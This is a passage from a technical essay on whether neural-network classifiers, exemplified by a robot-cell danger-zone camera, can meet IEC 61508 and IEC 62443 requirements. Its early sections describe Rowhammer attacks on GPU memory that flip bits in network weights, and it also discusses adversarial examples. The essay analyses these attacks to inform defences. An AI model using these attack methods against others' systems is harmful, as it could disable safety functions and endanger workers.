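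Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, deliberately flipped such bits in the memory of an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation graphics processor (GPU), using an effect called Rowhammer. Memory chips hold bits as electric charge in rows of cells, and each access to a row slightly disturbs its neighbours. If a program accesses one row often enough before the chip next refreshes the charge, a nearby bit can flip. On the A6000 this took at least 12,300 accesses. The memory has a defence that appears to track up to 16 busy rows in each bank (a section of the chip) and refresh their neighbours, so the attack overwhelmed it by accessing 17 or more rows in turn. The researchers found eight bits they could flip, spread over four banks.

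They then used these bits to attack other people's networks. The attacker shares the GPU with the victim and has no special privileges. He reserves memory, finds a weak bit in it and releases the piece containing that bit, which the memory manager then allocates to the victim's program. The researchers made 50 attempts on each network, which took about half an hour, and moved the victim's data each time so that the bit fell on a different weight. They reported the worst result. The table shows the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly.

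| Network | Before | After a flip in the top exponent bit | After a flip in a fraction bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66 | 0.10 | 56.64 |
| VGG16 | 72.22 | 0.08 | 72.20 |
| ResNet50 | 80.26 | 0.08 | 80.24 |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20 | 0.08 | 77.20 |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92 | 0.04 | 69.84 |

The test images fall into 1,000 classes, so random guessing would score about 0.1%. Flipping the top exponent bit left these networks no more accurate than guessing, while the worst of 50 flips in the fraction lowered accuracy by at most 0.08 percentage points. A random flip from radiation is much more likely to be harmless than an attacker's, since most of the 16 bits matter far less than the top exponent bit. Lin and colleagues found no flips on two other GPUs, the A100 and the RTX 3080, though they suspect that better attack patterns might produce some.

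In the danger-zone camera, the effect would depend on which weight changed and how the designer wrote the stop rule. A huge weight may push every image towards "person", which is a safe failure, or towards "clear", which is a dangerous one. It may also make the arithmetic exceed the largest value the format can hold, and the score can then become "not a number". Standard computer arithmetic treats any greater-than comparison with this value as false. A rule that stops the arm when the score for "person" exceeds 0.1 would then never stop it, whereas a rule that lets the arm move only while the score for "clear" exceeds 0.95 would stop it at once.

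A signature on the weights file does not help here, because the bit flips after the computer has checked and loaded the file. The usual remedy is error-correcting memory, which stores extra check bits with each block of data so that it can correct one flipped bit per block and detect two. Lin and colleagues concluded in 2025 that it would stop their attack, but would take up about 6.5% of the memory and slow machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. *GPUBreach* (2026), a paper on a related attack, reports that two cloud providers supply the A6000 and the smaller A4000 with error correction off by default.

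A year later, error correction looked like a weaker remedy. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to access the rows next to the target more often than the decoy rows. With error correction off, this attack flipped about 114,000 bits per gigabyte on the A6000, against 16 in the earlier attack. In four banks with error correction on, it still caused 94 errors that the memory detected but could not correct, and one that it did not detect. In the undetected case, three bits had flipped in the same block. The error-correcting code could not distinguish this from a single flip elsewhere, so the memory flipped a fourth bit and reported a successful correction.

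A short calculation explains why the same memory copes with radiation and fails against this attack. If $n$ flipped bits land at random among $N$ blocks, the expected number of blocks with two flips is about

$$\frac{n^2}{2N}.$$

The figures in *GPUThor* imply that the A6000 has eight banks per gigabyte, each with about 8.4 million blocks of 16 bytes. With two flips per bank, as in the 2025 attack, the formula gives about $2 \times 10^{-7}$ pairs of flips in the same block, so such a pair would almost never occur. With the 14,311 flips per bank that Lin and colleagues reached without error correction, it gives about 12 pairs. They counted 26, 15, 7 and 5 in the four banks. The attacker did not have to aim for these pairs, because enough flips produce them by chance. Radiation causes few flips, so the memory can correct each one before a second arrives, and engineers can estimate the rate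 of the remaining errors and add it to the hardware calculation. Nobody can estimate such a rate for an attacker, who may have a method next year that flips a thousand times as many bits.

NVIDIA's guidance has changed accordingly. OSG (2026), a body that coordinates shared computing for research, summarises it in a notice to its members. They should switch on error correction but not treat it as a complete mitigation, isolate the GPU from the host computer's memory, and monitor corrected and uncorrected errors. Monitoring serves both safety and security, because a rising count of corrected errors can mean that a chip is wearing out or that someone is hammering it. The plant's operators want to know in either case. According to Lin and colleagues, though, the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

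Few factory cameras face this attack today. The attacker has to run their own programs on the GPU that holds the weights, which is normal in a cloud but unusual in a camera with its own computer. The 2026 attack also produced no flips on the newer types of GPU memory tested, and the demonstration with error correction on took over the host computer rather than spoiling a classifier. The two papers are still relevant to premise 2. Safety and security need the same property of the memory, and the same kind of measure helps both, but a measure strong enough against accidents can be far too weak against an attacker.

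### A wrong model that nobody has altered

Suppose that every bit is as the developers left it and the processor makes no mistakes, but the camera outputs "clear" while somebody crouches in the danger zone. The camera has full integrity under the definition by Avižienis and colleagues. Perhaps surprisingly, it also has functional integrity as *Integrity* defines it, because the network has always missed crouching people and so its behaviour has not changed. It lacks information integrity, because the output "clear" does not match the real world.

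Errors of this kind are common. Before any attack, the ResNet50 in the table misclassified about one image in five. Doran reports that in industrial practice, the rate at which classifiers pass faulty products as good stays between 0.5% and 5%. He concludes that such classifiers are suitable for giving advice but not for making decisions. His figures date from 2022 and concern product inspection, so they are weak evidence about a modern network that detects people. Whatever the error rate, though, protecting a network against alteration also preserves the faults it had when the developers delivered it.

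An adversarial example also leaves the network unaltered and the processor working perfectly. The attacker changes the input instead, perhaps with a printed pattern on a jacket. Doran describes such perturbations as vulnerabilities in the security sense and integrity issues in the safety sense, so he includes them in the overlap. But if integrity means that nothing has improperly altered the system, the overlap includes them only if the scene in front of the camera counts as part of the system. A plant can control who loads files onto a camera much more easily than it can control what people wear.

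### A better model that nobody authorised

A technician is tired of the camera raising false alarms and missing workers. He downloads a newer network that scores higher on a public test and loads it into the camera without telling anyone. Suppose the new network really is better, and the arm now stops in more of the cases where it should.

By the IEC 61508 definition alone, safety integrity has risen, because the safety function is more likely to work. *Integrity* describes a milder case. Someone changes the code, with or without authority, and some functions become less reliable and others more so, but the overall probability stays the same. Many engineers would say that the system's integrity has suffered, but by the definition it hasn't changed. *Integrity* takes this as a sign that a probability is a poor fit for the ordinary meaning of the word.

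A safety assessor would object to the technician's network as firmly as a security assessor would, but for a different reason. IEC 61508 treats modification as a lifecycle phase with its own work, and the evidence for the old network does not apply to the new one. A higher average score cannot replace that evidence. Doran trained a network twice on the same data and got similar recognition rates but different sets of errors, so a network with a higher score can still miss a person the old one would have detected. Even if the new network is better, the safety assessor does not know that it is. The security assessor would object because anyone who can load a good network without authorization could also load a bad one.

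Authorisation alone is not enough to ensure integrity either. *Integrity* gives the example of Apple's "goto fail" bug of 2014, which made an essential function fail even though it arrived in a properly issued operating-system update. An authorised maintainer may also install a file that someone tampered with earlier. *Integrity* proposes functional integrity as a remedy, but this definition requires behaviour to stay the same, so it also counts an authorised improvement as a loss of integrity. This would be a nuisance with a classifier that its supplier retrains every few months.

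### What the two standards share

| | Does what the specification requires | Nothing has improperly altered it | Rigorous, traceable development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit flip in a weight | No, if the bit matters | No | Yes, for the model as released |
| Wrong model, unaltered | No | Yes | Possibly |
| Better model, unauthorised | Yes, more often than before | No | No, as far as anyone at the plant can show |

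Both standards depend on integrity in much the same sense, the absence of improper alteration. If a component has been improperly altered, the safety case no longer describes the product on the machine, and the security level no longer serves its purpose. A manufacturer can use one set of measures to provide most of this integrity for both standards, if the measures meet the stricter requirement. For protection against deliberate change, the security requirement will nearly always be stricter, since a signature also reveals accidental damage to a file. Safety may set the stricter requirement for how soon the system must detect a change and how it must respond.

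Both standards also require rigorous development, and one set of version records and traceable requirements could serve both. However, the safety assessor looks for mistakes that could leave the arm moving, while the security assessor looks for weaknesses that someone could exploit.

IEC 61508 also requires the function to be correct, often enough and under all the stated conditions, which protection against alteration cannot ensure. IEC 62443 also requires resistance that matches the attacker, proof of who made a change, and properties such as confidentiality that have no direct counterpart in the safety function. Doran's claim therefore holds for a narrower property than his phrase suggests. That property is very valuable for a conventional program, because the developers have usually established by other means that the program is correct, whereas the correctness of a neural network is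 still in dispute.

### One set of requirements for safety and security levels

Engineers can test how much work they can do once for both safety and security by writing a single list of requirements and deriving the levels from it. In *A requirements model for AI algorithms in functional safety-critical systems*, Klüver, Greisbach and colleagues (2024) built such a list for safety, selecting 44 requirements from standards, the literature and their own experience. Two of them work in industry, one at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs and one at the testing organisation TÜV Nord. The list includes explainability, deterministic behaviour, hazard and risk analysis, coding standards and the architecture of the whole system. Two of the requirements concern alteration: there must be no external access, and users must be unable to modify the software.

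For each of SIL 1, SIL 2 and SIL 3, and for "not suitable", the team then wrote down an ideal profile, which gives the degree to which a development would meet each requirement. The profiles go into a small two-layer network that they call a self-enforcing network. Its weights do not start out random, as a classifier's do. The network computes the weight between requirement $a$ and outcome $o$ directly from the experts' value $v_{ao}$,

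$$w_{ao} = c \, v_{ao} \, f_a,$$

where $c$ is a fixed learning rate of 0.1 and $f_a$ is the importance of the requirement, 1.0 for explainability and for features of the whole system and 0.5 for general requirements. A developer enters how far a project meets each requirement, and the network reports which profile is most similar, once by a weighted sum and once by distance. Anyone can trace a result back to the values that the experts entered.

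Klüver and colleagues tried it on four cases:

| Development | Result |
|---|---|
| Simple deterministic network with explanations | SIL 2 |
| Deep learning without explanations | Not suitable |
| Deep learning with the beginnings of explanations | SIL 1 by distance, not suitable by weighted sum |
| Rule-based algorithm | SIL 3 |

The danger-zone camera would probably fall into one of the two deep-learning rows. However, the results follow from the profiles, which are the judgement of a few people. The authors acknowledge this and would like to involve more experts. They validated the network by feeding the ideal profiles back in and checking that it recognised them. This shows that the network stores the profiles correctly, but they did not compare its outputs with the decisions of independent assessors.

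A more serious problem is that the simple deterministic network reached SIL 2 with a score of zero for hazard and risk analysis. Under IEC 61508, this analysis determines the safety function and its required SIL, so a project without it cannot claim a SIL 2 function. The method allows this result because it combines the requirements into a measure of overall similarity, so good scores elsewhere made up for the missing analysis.

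For security, Klüver and colleagues only suggest that someone could replace their list with the requirements of IEC 62443 Parts 4-1 and 4-2 and obtain security levels in the same way. The method suits security levels even less, because an assessor has to compare each foundational requirement separately. A camera with excellent confidentiality and no protection for its weights could be rated as similar to an SL 2 product without meeting SL 2. A plain checklist that reports the lowest score would be closer to the standard's requirements.

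## Which software requirements of IEC 61508 a classifier can meet

A supplier who wants systematic capability 2 for the danger-zone classifier has to work through Part 3 of IEC 61508, which covers software. The contents list of IEC's 2025 draft includes the safety requirements specification, design, code, module tests, integration, validation and later modification. Under IEC's draft of Part 1, a supplier can claim conformity only by showing that the product satisfies every relevant requirement, so failing any one of them blocks the claim.

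Whether a classifier can meet a requirement depends largely on which part of the camera's software the requirement concerns. Programmers wrote all the ordinary code that reads and scales the image, does the multiplications and additions, compares the score with a threshold and sends the stop signal. The weights are numbers produced by training. ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces without changes, makes the same distinction. Without its weights, a model contains little knowledge of the application, much like a software library or a compiler, and engineers can often handle it under IEC 61508 as they would any other software. The weights contain the knowledge about people, and they cause nearly all the difficulty in meeting the requirements.

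### A function that nobody could specify

Every later step can use the blade cover's 5 mm limit. A programmer codes it as a comparison, a tester knows in advance what should happen at 4 mm and at 6 mm, and an assessor checks the product against it.

The camera has no such limit, because a function that people could write down as rules would not need a neural network. A more disciplined project would therefore have had the same gap in its specification.

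*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) examines the road-vehicle standard derived from IEC 61508 and finds the conflict with machine learning in its V-model. In a V-model, developers refine a specification step by step down to code, then test each level against its specification on the way back up. This assumes that they can fully specify what a component does and verify each refinement. A component trained on data breaks this assumption because a training set is always incomplete.

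A vague specification also makes it unclear what counts as a failure. According to TR 5469, it can undermine the definition of tolerable risk, because the safety function depends on the specification. For example, unless someone has decided whether a hand reaching over the line is "a person in the zone", developers can't tell whether failing to detect the hand is a dangerous miss. TR 5469 describes two ways to make the function complete, which can be combined. Developers can write an extremely detailed specification or try to cover the whole environment, for instance with training data.

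*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) rewords the software requirements of ISO 26262 for machine learning. In the original, the safety requirements must address every software function whose failure could violate a higher-level safety requirement. If the network also counts workers for the shift statistics, that output needs no safety requirement. The reworded version keeps this requirement but also requires developers to define the strongest partial behavioural specification they can, which means writing down as much of the required behaviour as possible.

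For the camera, a partial specification might require that the label stay the same when the image shifts by one pixel, that a completely black image never give "clear", and that the network detect an upright adult in full view. A tester can check each of these conditions, but together they don't define a person. The rest of the definition has to come from the training data, which the supplier can specify by listing postures, clothing, lighting and obstructions, with a minimum number of images for each. An assessor can count the images against this list, but whether the list is complete is a matter of judgement. A posture that nobody thought of will be missing from the list and the training images, and probably from the test images.

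### The requirements one by one

The table gives a verdict for each requirement, separately for the ordinary program and for the weights.

| Requirement | Ordinary program | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Safety requirements specification | Applies as written | Partly: some conditions on behaviour, plus a specification of the data |
| Architecture and detailed design | Applies as written | Only down to the level of the whole network |
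| Coding standards | Apply as written | No meaning |
| Module testing | Applies as written | Only for the whole network |
| Structural coverage | Applies as written | No meaning |
| Traceability | Applies as written | To the data, but not to single weights |
| Integration with the hardware | Applies as written | Applies as written |
| Validation | Applies as written | Applies, but the result is an error rate |
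| Modification | Applies as written | Applies, but every change affects the whole network |

Software designers divide a program into modules so that they can understand and check each one separately. The supplier can do this with the camera's program and treat the network as one module. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* recommends permitting machine learning only for such components, not end to end. If a single network took in images and moved the arm directly, the system would have no internal interface that anyone could specify. Designers choose the number and sizes of the layers inside the danger-zone network, but training determines what each layer does.

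A coding standard is a set of rules for writing source code, such as a rule that every variable must have a starting value. Under IEC 61508-3, developers can systematically review the C++ libraries that carry out a network's calculations, an example given in TR 5469. Coding rules can't apply to a file of weights because it contains no source code.

A classifier's weights differ from ordinary configuration data because nobody can give a reason for one weight among millions. An engineer who sets a conveyor's speed limit to 0.5 metres per second can give a reason for that number, and a reviewer can disagree with it. The supplier might still try to present the weights as configuration data, since many safety controllers run a fixed program that reads its settings from a file, and a classifier's program reads its weights in a similar way. IEC's draft of Part 3 has an annex on systems configured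 by application data, and IEC's summary of the final draft mentions a separate annex with guidance on data-driven systems.

### Testing and coverage

In module testing, a tester runs one piece of software on its own and compares the output with the expected result. The tester needs a test oracle, a source of information for deciding whether a test has passed. A hand calculation can be the oracle for a routine that multiplies two tables of numbers. It can also show whether the computer has done the arithmetic correctly in the seventh layer of the network, but nobody knows what that layer should output for a crouching person. Only the final label has an expected value, which comes from whoever labelled the image. The entire network is therefore the smallest learned module that anyone can test against its purpose.

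A passed test also reveals less about a network than about ordinary code. If the blade cover's program reacts correctly at 5.1 mm, it will react correctly at 5.2 mm, because the same comparison handles both. Testers can therefore pick a few values on either side of the limit and treat each as a representative of its range. A network has no such ranges that a tester could read from the code, and adversarial examples show that two nearly identical images can get different labels. Testing every image is out of the question, since a picture of 307,200 pixels with 256 brightness values each has

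$$256^{307{,}200} \approx 10^{740{,}000}$$

possible versions. Almost all of them look like noise, but the number that could occur in a factory is still far beyond any test set.

Structural coverage measures how much of a program the tests have exercised, for instance the share of its statements or branches. It is useful because code that no test has run may contain an undetected fault. In the kind of network described earlier, every image passes through the same multiplications and additions, so a single photograph of an empty floor executes practically every statement. The rectifying step is a kind of branch, since each unit either passes its sum on or outputs zero, but a few images may be enough to make most units do both. The camera's network could therefore reach nearly full coverage even if its weights were random.

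A tester could instead record which combinations of active and inactive units occur. This comes closer to what the network has learned, because each combination corresponds to a different linear calculation. But a network with only 1,000 such units has up to $2^{1000}$ combinations, or about $10^{301}$, so the measured coverage would always be close to zero. A useful measure has to lie between these extremes, and there must be evidence that networks with higher coverage miss fewer people.

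### Traceability

Traceability means that an assessor can follow a requirement to its design decision, code and test, and can trace any line of code back to the reason it exists. The stop rule is easy to trace. If the requirement is to stop the arm unless the score for "clear" exceeds 0.95, the assessor can find this number in the code and in the test report.

No weight or group of weights corresponds to the requirement to detect crouching people. *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (Zhang and Li, 2019) describes an experiment on image networks which found that meaning lies in the whole space of activations, not in individual neurons. The supplier can still trace the requirement to a group of training images, the test images of crouching people, and the share of those test images that the network recognised. Tracing it this way would have exposed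 the missing photographs in the earlier example before anyone installed the camera. It does not show why the network recognises a particular person, or whether the network relies on something accidental, such as the colour of the floor in the training images.

### Validation and modification

Validation tests the finished safety function against its requirements, so it suits the camera better than the earlier steps do. People walk, crouch and reach into the zone under the specified lighting, and testers check whether the arm stops in time. The test includes the threshold, the stop signal and the brake. For the blade cover, one failure means there is a fault to find and fix. A network will nearly always miss someone if the test is long enough, so the result is a miss rate. Whether such a rate can count towards a SIL is a separate statistical question.

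IEC (2010) includes requirements for any organisation that modifies safety-related software. Suppose the factory reports that the camera misses crouching people. In ordinary software, a developer corrects the responsible function, shows which other functions depend on it, and retests those. With the network, the supplier adds photographs to the training data and retrains it. Retraining changes practically every weight, so no part of the tested network stays the same. The new network, like the one the technician downloaded, may miss people whom the old one detected.

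The modification requirements still make sense, but the result of every impact analysis is that everything may have changed. IEC's summary of the third edition lists new requirements on regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests after a change to catch new faults. For a network, the supplier has to repeat the full set of tests after every change. Repeated use also makes the test images less trustworthy, as it does the validation images, so each release will need some new test images. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) lists the lack of a standard process for reducing risk during learning and relearning as one of the gaps between the two kinds of development.

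A network that keeps learning in the factory would undergo constant modification. Zhang and Li note that a network with fixed weights behaves deterministically, so engineers may be able to verify it before it goes into service, while one that keeps learning needs verification as it runs.

### Which properties verification research has addressed

IEC 61508-3 also lists properties that each step should achieve, such as completeness or repeatability. A supplier who cannot use the usual technique might look for another that achieves the same property. Zhang and Li found 950 papers on testing and verifying neural networks in safety-critical control, selected 83 published between 2011 and 2018, and assigned the methods in those papers to nine properties in four steps of the lifecycle. The table shows where they found no method.

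| Step | Properties with at least one method | Properties with none |
|---|---|---|
| Software architecture design | Correctness, freedom from intrinsic faults, understandability, verifiable and testable design, fault tolerance | Completeness, defence against common cause failure |
| Module testing and integration | Completeness, correctness, repeatability | Precisely defined testing configuration |
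| Integration of hardware and software | Correctness | Completeness, repeatability, precisely defined testing configuration |
| Software verification | Completeness, correctness | Repeatability, precisely defined testing configuration |

Eight of the nineteen combinations are empty, but they don't all matter equally. Zhang and Li explain that a precisely defined testing configuration was outside the scope of the papers they selected, so this gap partly reflects their search. A supplier can fix and record the versions of the network, the test images and the computer without new research.

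Defence against common cause failure is a more worrying gap. Such a failure affects several parts at once, as when a faulty sensor leads two networks to make the same mistake. Zhang and Li note that DeepXplore, a tool that generates tests by running several networks with the same task, cannot produce a test case if all of them misclassify an image in the same way. Shared mistakes also limit how much a second network can add to the camera, since two networks trained on the same photographs may both miss crouching people.

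The gap in completeness results from the missing specification. An architecture is complete if it addresses all the safety needs and constraints. Zhang and Li think completeness depends on other properties, including a full understanding of how the network behaves.

Even where Zhang and Li found studies of a requirement, a classifier may not be able to meet it. The only study they found on the correctness of the architecture was of a network that compresses the decision rules of an aircraft collision avoidance system. The network's developers could check it against those rules, but the camera's developers have no such specification. Understandability had the most papers, 31, but Zhang and Li consider explanations of individual predictions and pictures of the inner layers "not meaningful for safety assurance". They prefer methods that turn a network's logic into something like a decision tree,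 but these were rare and worked mostly on small networks.

Formal verification, which proves mathematically that software has a stated property, worked poorly on large networks. One method handled networks with three layers and at most 64 inputs, whereas the camera has 307,200 inputs. That limit dates from before 2019, and the tools will have improved since, but even a better tool needs a property to prove. It could prove that small changes in brightness never change the label for a given image, which is part of the partial specification. It cannot prove that the network detects people until somebody has defined a person mathematically.

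Zhang and Li conclude that the activities in IEC 61508-3 remain valid for neural networks, but that most of them need new techniques. This agrees fairly well with the table of requirements above. The table's verdicts are somewhat harsher because coding standards and structural coverage were designed for code that people write, and a new technique for networks would have little in common with them beyond the name.

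### The entry on artificial intelligence in the 2010 edition

The 2010 edition mentions AI in Table A.2 of Part 3, which lists software techniques. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020), by safety specialists at the train maker Siemens Mobility and the testing organisation TÜV Rheinland, quotes two neighbouring entries from the table, "Artificial intelligence / fault correction" and "Dynamic reconfiguration". Both are graded NR (not recommended) for SIL 2 to SIL 4. The camera needs SIL 2, so if the first entry applies to it, its use of AI is not recommended.

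On a broad reading, the table discourages any learned function. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* treats the repeated learning of a network as a form of dynamic reconfiguration, which would mean that the table discourages machine learning. Zhang and Li also read the standard broadly, and write that it is not applicable to verifying software based on neural networks because it does not recommend AI technologies.

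Braband and Schäbe read the entry as a rule about what a system does after a fault. If one of two cameras in the robot cell broke down and an AI program decided how to rearrange the remaining equipment to keep production going, the program would be correcting a fault, and the resulting system would be hard to predict. The danger-zone classifier recognises people whenever the arm is running and corrects no faults, so in their terms it is a feature of the control system and the entry does not apply to it.

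The narrow reading fits the text better. Part 7 of the standard, which Braband and Schäbe also quote, describes AI as a support for forecasting and correcting faults, for maintenance and for supervision, and adds that "the rules might be derived directly from the specifications". This sounds like the expert systems of the 1980s, in which people wrote the rules, and almost the opposite of a network trained because there was no specification. The broad reading is somewhat plausible for a network that keeps learning in service, since it does reconfigure itself, but weak for the camera, whose weights stay fixed after training.

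The narrow reading removes one discouragement for the supplier, but the requirements on specification, testing and traceability still apply. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, also identifies these requirements as the obstacle. Developers build AI with methods very different from those that conventional safety standards recommend, so they cannot show compliance with accepted good practice in the usual way and have to fill the gap with other safety arguments. The IET adds that there are no generally agreed norms yet for good practice with AI. An assessor therefore has to judge an unfamiliar argument with little to compare it to.

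### Technology classes and usage levels

TR 5469 tries to bring order to these arguments by sorting AI in two ways, by how well existing standards fit the technology and by what the technology does in the system. It defines three technology classes:

- Class I: developers can build and review the technology with existing functional safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
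- Class III: existing standards do not work, and no known methods can make up for it.

The usage levels run from A to D. The examples in the right-hand column are illustrations.

| Usage level | Role of the AI technology | In the robot cell |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, with automated decisions possible | The classifier that stops the arm |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, without automated decisions | A network that reports a dirty lens to maintenance |
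| B1 | Used only in development, with automated decisions possible in the function developed | A program that generates the code of the stop rule |
| B2 | Used only in development, without automated decisions in the function | A program that suggests further test images |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A planner that keeps the arm away from people, so that it has to stop less often |
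| D | Outside the safety function and without effect on it, because of sufficient separation | A network that counts workpieces |

Developers can use the risk reduction concepts of existing standards for Class I at every level. They can also use them for Classes II and III at level D, because the separation protects the safety function whatever the network does. For Class II at levels A1 to C, developers need what TR 5469 calls an appropriate set of requirements. For Class III at these levels, TR 5469 states that no suitable set was known when it was published. It also limits levels A1 to C to technology that learns during development, so a classifier that kept learning in the factory could be used only at level D.

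Parts of the danger-zone camera can fall into different classes. Its machine code and libraries can belong to Class I, but according to TR 5469 the deep learning model will probably fall into Class II or III. A learned function can also belong to Class I if engineers can analyse and verify its parameters after training. For instance, if training produced a rule with three parameters, an engineer could compare it with known physics and then treat it like a hand-written rule. TR 5469 describes neural networks as often too complex for this.

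The choice between Class II and Class III determines whether the camera's network can be used to stop the arm, and the scheme is least helpful in making this choice. The choice depends on whether additional methods can achieve the necessary risk reduction, which is what the supplier and the assessor disagree about. A supplier who believes that enough testing makes up for the missing specification will choose Class II, while an assessor who doubts it will choose Class III, and both can cite the same definition. The class can also change without any change to the network if somebody publishes a convincing new method.

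### The three-stage realization principle

TR 5469 offers a procedure for deriving acceptance criteria for technology that cannot follow existing standards directly. It divides an AI system into three stages: acquiring data, inducing knowledge (which includes training) from data and human knowledge, and processing that produces outputs. For each stage, developers choose the properties they want, link them to more specific topics, find methods for each topic, and derive criteria for accepting the results. The following example shows how this might look for the camera, with invented numbers.

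| Stage | Desired property | Method | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | Images represent everyone who may enter the zone | Count images by posture and lighting | At least 2,000 for each combination |
| Knowledge induction | Labels are stable under small changes | Vary the brightness of test images by 10% | Same label for 99.9% of them |
| Processing | The target computer calculates correctly | Compare its labels with those from the development computer | No differences on the test set |

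The procedure replaces a missing specification with smaller questions that people can answer, and whose answers others can criticise. An assessor can object that 2,000 images are too few, but has nothing specific to dispute in the claim that "the network was trained carefully". The stages also draw attention to the data, which have no obvious place in the conventional software lifecycle.

However, the table does not show that the camera's dangerous failures stay below $10^{-6}$ per hour, because no formula leads from 2,000 images per posture to a failure rate. TR 5469 requires an overall acceptance argument that connects the criteria to general principles for accepting risk, such as reducing it as low as reasonably practicable, but the procedure does not supply that connection. TR 5469 mentions an assurance case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence, as one possible form for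 the acceptance argument.

Annex A of TR 5469 assesses how far IEC 61508-3 applies to the elements of AI technology. It gives an example of how to extend the existing catalogue of measures against systematic failures to AI, and it best suits lower-level elements such as libraries and machine code. The elements also include the tools that train and compile a network, and confidence in these tools must be established separately. The annex is informative, so it contains no binding requirements. A supplier can use it to structure a discussion with an assessor but cannot claim compliance with it in place of compliance with Part 3.

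### The third edition and ISO/IEC TS 22440

The third edition of IEC 61508 uses the technology classes to bring AI into its scope. The draft of Part 1 applies to Class I software as it stands, and to Class II in combination with additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification on AI and functional safety. It does not apply to Class III. In the scope IEC published for the draft of Part 3, the document "does apply" to Class I, and Classes II and III follow after a semicolon with no verb or condition. Taken literally, Part 3 would cover all three classes. But the sentence is visibly garbled and numbers the definitions of the classes differently from Part 1, so it may be left over from an unfinished edit and could even be missing a "not".

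This matters for the camera if an assessor puts its network in Class III. The supplier could not use the standard for the network under the Part 1 wording, but could try to under the literal wording of Part 3. The first outcome is more consistent with TR 5469, which defines Class III by the absence of suitable methods.

IEC registered the final text of Part 3 for formal approval on 1 June 2026. Voting on Parts 1 and 3 closes on 13 November 2026, and the project entries still list both as in development. Neither entry's summary mentions Class III. According to IEC's summary for Part 1, the requirements related to the clarifications on AI, human factors and security are limited to the hazard and risk analysis, with references to external guidance for the rest. The new edition will therefore specify which AI software it covers, but suppliers will have to find most of the guidance on handling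 that software elsewhere.

TS 22440 is meant to fill this gap, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* for the guidance part describes a joint working group of the AI and functional safety committees, and includes general considerations on how security threats can affect an AI system's safety. The requirements part covers processes, methods and architectures, and ISO/IEC intends engineers to use it together with functional safety standards. Unlike TR 5469, it would give an assessor requirements to check a Class II network against.

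Its progress is less clear than that of IEC 61508. The entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* records only that the project joined the work programme on 6 May 2024. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains the examples, was still a committee draft when the comment period closed on 11 April 2026. If the requirements part is at a similar stage, the third edition of IEC 61508 could appear before the document a supplier needs to apply it to the camera's network.

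## Whether a classifier's error rate can count toward a safety integrity level

IEC 61508 defines safety integrity as a probability, but the miss rate that the camera's supplier measures in validation is hard to compare with it, because the standard treats every software failure as systematic and requires prescribed development techniques instead of a calculation. In the same 2020 paper that discusses the standard's entry on AI, Braband and Schäbe propose treating a classifier's errors much like random hardware failures and counting both toward the same failure budget.

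### The proposal by Braband and Schäbe

Braband and Schäbe start from the hazard analysis, which treats a control system as a black box. To determine the required SIL, analysts ask what happens if the system fails and whether anything else would prevent the harm. A nursing robot that gives out medicine needs a SIL whether programmers wrote its rules or a network learned them, while an assistance system normally needs none if a human can always override it. Few people would dispute this, but it determines only which SIL the function needs. Braband and Schäbe accept that the rules for showing that a system achieves that SIL may depend on what is inside the system.

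Braband and Schäbe then argue that a learned model is a statistical model. Fitting a straight line to measurements means choosing the slope and offset that minimise the error. Training does the same with millions of weights and a far more flexible curve, so it has the same problems. They illustrate these with four small data sets that Anscombe published in 1973. All four have the same fitted line and the same quality of fit to two decimal places, but one is a line with ordinary scatter, another is a curve, a third is a line with one stray point, and in the fourth a single distant point determines the slope. Similarly, a classifier that is right 99.5% of the time might make rare mistakes with everybody, or it might miss one particular worker every time.

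An error rate is therefore meaningful only if the model is of the right kind, the training data represent later use, and developers can detect outliers and justify their loss function. To support the first condition, Braband and Schäbe cite a theorem that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if it has enough units. The theorem offers limited support because it guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them from a finite set of images.

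If the conditions hold, the model's errors are statistically predictable, so an engineer can state how often the camera will miss someone, though not whom it will miss next. Braband and Schäbe conclude that engineers can allocate part of the budget for dangerous random failures to the model and otherwise carry out the assessment as usual. This is stricter in one respect than normal practice for conventional software, where engineers assume that the prescribed techniques have made failures negligible and deduct nothing from the budget.

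### Their example with two classes

Braband and Schäbe work through a system that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measured value. The same calculation works for a very simple version of the camera. Suppose the network gives each image one number $X$, which tends to be higher when the zone is empty, and the camera reports a person if $X \le z$. Suppose also that $X$ follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) in both classes, with mean $m_P$ and spread $\sigma_P$ for images of people, and $m_C$ and $\sigma_C$ for images of a clear zone. If $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $t$, the two error probabilities are

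$$\alpha = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{z - m_P}{\sigma_P}\right), \qquad \beta = \Phi\!\left(\frac{z - m_C}{\sigma_C}\right).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the probability of missing a person and $\beta$ is the probability of a false alarm. Suppose the scores have a mean of 0 for images with a person and 5 for empty images, with a standard deviation of 1 in both classes. At a threshold of 3, the camera misses 0.13% of people and raises a false alarm for 2.3% of empty images. Lowering the threshold to 2 swaps the two error rates.

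In practice nobody knows the means and spreads, so developers have to estimate them from samples. Suppose 100 images of people happen to give a mean of exactly 0 and a spread of exactly 1. The true values could be worse, so Braband and Schäbe replace each estimate with a confidence bound on the unfavourable side, which the true value exceeds with a small probability $\gamma$:

$$m_P^{+} = m_P + t_{n-1}\,\frac{\sigma_P}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \sigma_P^{+} = \sigma_P\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\chi^2_{n-1}}},$$

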